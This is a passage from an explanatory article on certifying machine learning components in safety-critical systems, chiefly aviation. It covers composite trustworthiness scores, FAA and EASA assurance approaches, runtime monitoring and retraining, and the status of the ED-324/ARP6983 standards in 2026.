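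*AgentAudit* (2026), a rival method for AI agents that plan tasks and use software tools, keeps the weighted sum but adds a veto. It combines ten scores into a total out of 100, which cannot exceed 30 if security, execution integrity or "tool faithfulness" scores 29.9 or less. The veto deals directly with fatal weaknesses, but only those its designers listed, and it can make the total drop sharply at the threshold. If security had a tenth of the weight, an agent with 30 for security and 100 for everything else would score 93, but lowering its security score to 29.9 would cut the total to 30. A small measurement error could therefore decide the outcome. The default weights have also not yet been calibrated against evidence.

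### Whose weights?

In the Choquet example, raising the joint weight of accuracy and robustness from 0.5 to 0.8 gives A 0.78 and B 0.69, which reverses the ranking. A manufacturer could therefore choose weights that favour the system it prefers. Mattioli and colleagues accept that the weights express a stakeholder's preferences, since the method is meant to represent them. They add that AI and safety engineers may know enough to set suitable thresholds and scores. That answer is fair when a company is choosing between its own prototypes, but weaker when the company shows the score to an authority, because the engineers who set the weights work for the applicant. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers declare and justify their weights and aggregation rules in a standard format, so that oversight bodies can compare them.

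*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) draws many sets of weights at random instead of fixing one, finds the best model for each set and recommends the model that wins most often. Users can make the draw favour the attributes they care about. On one benchmark of eight language models, GPT-4 came first when the weights favoured robustness, and Llama 2 came first when they were equal or favoured low toxicity.

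Sampling shows how much a result depends on the weights, but the result can still hide a weakness. If every set of weights is equally likely, detector A beats B in about 55% of draws, so the method recommends A despite its poor explanations. A user can prevent this by making weights that favour explainability more likely to be drawn, but that is again a judgement about weights.

### Scores and failure rates

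The most serious limitation for certification is that the overall score does not give a probability of failure, so 0.95 does not mean a 5% chance. Suppose the utility for accuracy is the share of correct answers. A camera that fails once in 1,000 images then scores 0.999, and one that fails once in 100,000 scores 0.99999. With equal weights, this hundredfold improvement adds about a tenth as much to the total as raising explainability from 0.20 to 0.21. A better utility function could raise the accuracy score by the same amount for every tenfold reduction in failures, but nobody could calculate the failure rate from a total that also includes explainability and data quality.

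Mattioli and colleagues interpret the scale as a degree of satisfaction, and according to the 2024 review, assessment also needs testing, expert review and continued monitoring. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) calculates the uncertainty of a composite score for credit-scoring models and for an AI agent, and finds that this uncertainty varies with the model and the aggregation rule. Such an interval shows how precisely someone has estimated the score, but it doesn't measure how often the system will fail.

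In *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, Ladj and Boussif (2025) cite Mattioli's work but start from the risk assessment that railways already carry out, in which engineers identify hazards, analyse their consequences and derive safety requirements to control them. Ladj and Boussif would widen the definition of risk to cover attributes such as transparency and fairness. Their proposal is still an outline, but it keeps each hazard separate, so good explanations cannot offset a missed obstacle on the line. The leaf metrics remain useful in such a process, and in an assurance case, because each can serve as evidence for a specific requirement without being combined into a total score.

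## Certification, monitoring in operation and updates

Engineers need to know what the authority wants them to show before they put such evidence into an assurance case. In their 2022 paper, Mattioli and colleagues argue that certification standards should focus on the trained model's properties, such as robustness and explainability, and should not impose a type of model or a training technique. How deeply an applicant has to demonstrate a property would depend on how much the safety argument relies on it.

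A standard written this way can remain useful when the technology changes. Rules written around convolutional networks, the usual choice for images in 2015, would have been little use to a company that wanted a transformer five years later. But the applicant and the authority have to work out what evidence is good enough for each product.

### Intent, correctness and innocuousness

Mattioli and colleagues take their example from the FAA, which began looking in 2016 for a minimum set of "overarching properties" and had three by 2019. The FAA could certify a product if an applicant showed that the product had all of them.

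Intent means that the written functions correctly and completely describe what the system should do. Suppose the drone camera reports every drone wider than 30 centimetres, as its requirements specify, but the drones that cause trouble at this airport are 20 centimetres wide. The camera fails on intent even if it passes all its tests. Correctness means that the implementation performs the written functions under foreseeable operating conditions. Evidence of correctness includes error rates, robustness proofs and timing tests on the target hardware. Innocuousness is the FAA's condition that no unneeded part of the product may have an unacceptable effect on safety.

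Innocuousness is hard to apply to a neural network. In conventional software, an engineer can show that nobody can open a leftover maintenance menu in flight. A network has no such separate part, so the applicant has to rely on safeguards outside it, for instance by limiting what the camera's output can trigger so that a meaningless output causes at most a false alarm.

The applicant makes this argument in an assurance case. For the camera, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe as a warning system at one airport, with a separate claim below it for each property. The correctness claim might include a miss rate below 1 in 100,000, supported by 300,000 tests without a failure and by the assumption that the test images are independent and typical of the airport. Because the assumption is written down, a reviewer can ask whether all the images came from one week in June. The format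 gives less protection against omissions, since the argument can look complete even if nobody thought of traffic cones.

Mattioli and colleagues concede that the three properties are "too abstract to constitute an actionable and complete means of compliance". A developer cannot tell from the correctness property how many images to test or how much blur the camera has to tolerate. The 2022 paper leaves that refinement to later work.

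The FAA has since become more specific. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA expects applicants to set requirements on six characteristics of the trained model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Most of these can be measured, and they make correctness much more concrete. But no measurement of the model can show that 30 centimetres was the right limit, so intent still depends on people's judgement.

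### When a black box is acceptable

If a standard requires a property only where it is needed for the safety argument, some models won't have to be explainable. The 2022 paper demands explainability but makes an exception for black boxes. These positions are compatible if the demand applies to the whole system and the exception to the model inside it, a distinction Mattioli and colleagues do not draw. For example, a system could show an operator the picture, the track and the radar data behind an alert while the network stayed opaque.

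Whether an opaque network is acceptable also depends on whether a person acts on its output. If the camera closes a runway automatically within half a second, nobody has time to read an explanation, so safety has to depend on a low error rate and the fallback. If it advises a controller, an explanation may help the controller catch a mistake. The safety argument then relies on the explanation, so the applicant needs evidence that it accurately reflects how the network reached its output.

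The 2022 paper also waives the requirement for robustness where the safety assessment and the component's specification do not call for it. The exception is harder to defend here, because rain or a dirty lens would probably matter for any camera in a critical system.

EASA is stricter about black boxes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it wants every safety-related AI application to offer some explanation to its developers, certifiers and users. Applicants can still use a model that can't be fully understood, but EASA expects additional safety measures to compensate.

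### Monitoring in operation

Runtime assurance is one way to compensate. In the 2026 lifecycle paper from Thales, Mattioli and her co-authors describe a monitor that checks for anomalies, which they define as conditions outside the ODD. Assertions check that certain statements stay true while the system runs, such as the drone camera's rule against impossible jumps. When a check fails, the system raises an alert, switches to a backup or continues with reduced functions. For example, the camera's monitor might detect fog and switch to a radar and a human observer.

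The fallback has to suit the vehicle, since a driverless train can stop but an aircraft in flight cannot. The checks use computing power, memory and energy that the main function also needs. If the system has 40 milliseconds to process each camera image and the model takes 30, the checks have to finish in the remaining 10.

Mattioli and her co-authors expect runtime assurance to become more important as autonomy grows, because it compensates for the limits of assurance during development. EASA's classification helps explain why. At Level 1, AI assists a person, who can notice a bad suggestion and ignore it. At Level 2, the system makes some decisions itself under human oversight. At Level 3, people have little or no chance to intervene in real time, so software has to detect bad outputs. A more autonomous system also encounters more situations that its designers did not list.

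However, a monitor that checks for departures from the ODD will miss errors inside it, such as the traffic cone on a clear day, and assertions about tracks cannot reveal a drone that the network never detected. The monitor can also share the detector's weaknesses. For example, if both use the same camera images, low sun may cause both to fail.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that fog covers the airport 1% of the time, and that the monitor detects 95% of foggy minutes but also flags 2% of clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it detects 95 of the 100 foggy minutes and raises 198 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. An observer called out that often for nothing may stop taking the alerts seriously. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more fog.

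According to the lifecycle paper, swarms need to be monitored as a group, with checks and decisions coordinated across all the vehicles. For example, twenty drones might each respond correctly to a gust by landing immediately, but all land on the same road.

The more the safety argument relies on a monitor, the stronger the evidence for the monitor has to be. A simple rule on wind speed or visibility can be assessed under ED-12C like any other code, but a neural network trained to recognise unfamiliar images raises the same certification problem as the machine learning component it monitors.

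### New camouflage overnight

Some changes make a model less accurate without triggering its monitor. The lifecycle paper gives the example of an automatic tank detector. Overnight the enemy covers its tanks with vegetation, and the next morning the detector misses more of them. Craters, debris and dust also keep changing the look of the battlefield. A monitor might detect the dust but may well miss the camouflage, because a tank disguised as a bush looks like part of a field with bushes, which is inside the ODD. The army may learn of the problem only from a reconnaissance report or the loss of a vehicle.

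Engineers then have to retrain the model, and Mattioli and her co-authors say that repeating the whole W-shaped lifecycle for each update is "infeasible" because of the time and cost. Even if the team ran 300 tests on camouflaged tanks by morning without a single miss, the results would only support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% for that condition, and the team would still have to show that the new model works on everything else. With conventional software, engineers can often limit retesting to the parts that a change affects, but retraining can alter every parameter in a network, so they cannot assume that any of the old results still hold.

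The team could reduce the work by freezing the old detector and adding a small second one for camouflaged tanks. The evidence about what the old detector finds would remain valid, and the team would have to test the new detector and the false alarms the two produce together. The lifecycle paper proposes no specific method, but calls for research with the authorities on how to formalise the trade-off between safety and the mission, and how to report the resulting risk to bodies such as military command.

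The paper discusses only the tanks that the detector misses, but a hurried update can also cause false detections. If the model learns from the new training images to classify vehicles under branches as tanks, it may flag a farmer's trailer. A commander who accepts the update overnight needs both error rates, because missed tanks endanger the mission and nearby soldiers, and false detections can get civilians killed.

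Instead of being retrained at night, the detector could learn while it operates. Thales' 2024 position paper has a scale for how far a system adapts in operation. At level 0, the system does not change. At level 1, the possible outputs are fixed, but learning can change which one the system gives for a particular input. Level 2 is similar, except that the system draws its output from a probability distribution and learning changes the probabilities. At level 3, the system can generate new outputs or alter its own structure.

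These levels describe the type of change, which is a poor guide to the danger. A detector with only two outputs, "tank" and "no tank", would be at level 1 if it kept learning, but it could still learn to call ambulances tanks. For certification, it matters more whether the system changes during a mission or between missions, as the position paper also distinguishes. A detector that engineers retrain at night and freeze before morning is at level 0 throughout the next mission, so they can test and requalify the exact version that will operate. If the detector instead learns during the mission, nobody has tested the version in use by the afternoon. The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first approvals will focus on models that stay fixed after deployment.

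The lifecycle paper also argues that makers should increasingly sell AI as a service, with continuous monitoring and retraining, because a fixed product becomes outdated. This is reasonable for a detector whose targets keep changing, and it would also give Thales continuing work after the sale. But it depends on getting updates to the vehicle, and the 2024 paper itself warns that military systems often have weak or jammed connections.

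### Using AI to do the engineering

Teams under this kind of time pressure will want AI tools to help with requirements, tests and code. Mattioli and her co-authors support this, but advise against using AI both to write requirements and to validate them, because the same weakness could affect both steps. A language model that omits birds from the camera's requirements may also miss the omission when checking them. If a tool writes the requirements, a person or a different kind of method should check them. If engineers write them, an AI tool can look for gaps and contradictions. Software engineers should likewise review any code a tool generates.

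They also want a standard for qualifying AI tools, modelled on ED-215, the existing aviation standard for software tools. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, takes a similar view. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. Skimming 2,000 generated requirements in an afternoon is not full verification, and EASA warns in the same paper that people may trust AI systems too much.

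### Rules and approvals in late 2026

The aviation standard that Thales and Airbus are helping to write, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 by the American standards body SAE International, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In autumn 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Fateh Kaakai of Thales is one of the group's two chairs.

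The 2025 draft covers only models that developers train by supervised learning before deployment and then leave unchanged. It goes no higher than level C, which excludes software whose failure would have consequences in the two most serious classes. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate reports will cover. The restriction to supervised learning does not fit the 2022 principle that certification should impose no training technique. The committee chose it out of caution about a new technology and plans to include reinforcement learning in a second edition.

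Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different objection from the FAA, which is concerned that the standard emphasizes the development process more than the model that ends up in the aircraft. On this question, the 2022 paper by Mattioli and colleagues is closer to the FAA's position than to the standard her company co-chairs.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. It published its first proposal, covering AI that assists people or works with them, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September (Ryan 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting no learned components at levels A or B. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

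The European Union's AI Act affects aircraft mainly through these rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 2 excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not apply to a purely military tank detector. The exclusion would not cover an airport that bought a civil version of the same technology.

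Actual approvals have been modest. The clearest example in Bezzecchi and colleagues' account is a Collins function that uses a small neural network, in place of a slower algorithm, to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved a means of compliance, which settles what evidence it will accept for this function. Collins deliberately chose an easy case, a function at level D (the lowest level with any objectives) whose advice the pilot can ignore. Ford describes the Collins approach in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*: "We verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety". That is close to the property-based certification that Mattioli and colleagues proposed, though so far only for a function whose errors do little harm. Bezzecchi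 and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work lists no approved product.

Kaakai goes too far in telling passengers, in a Thales article, that they can board an aircraft with AI on it because "a framework is in place that guarantees the safe integration of AI". The central standard was still a draft in autumn 2026, and even a finished version would not guarantee safety. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its learned component. Defining the ODD and tracing it to the networks remains a key difficulty, and the Thales lifecycle depends on that step. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine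 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Later in the same article, Kaakai gives a better reason to board a plane. The flight controls of commercial aircraft contain no AI, and EASA does not currently envisage allowing it in the most critical functions. For now, keeping learned components out of functions whose failure could bring down the aircraft is the main protection for passengers.
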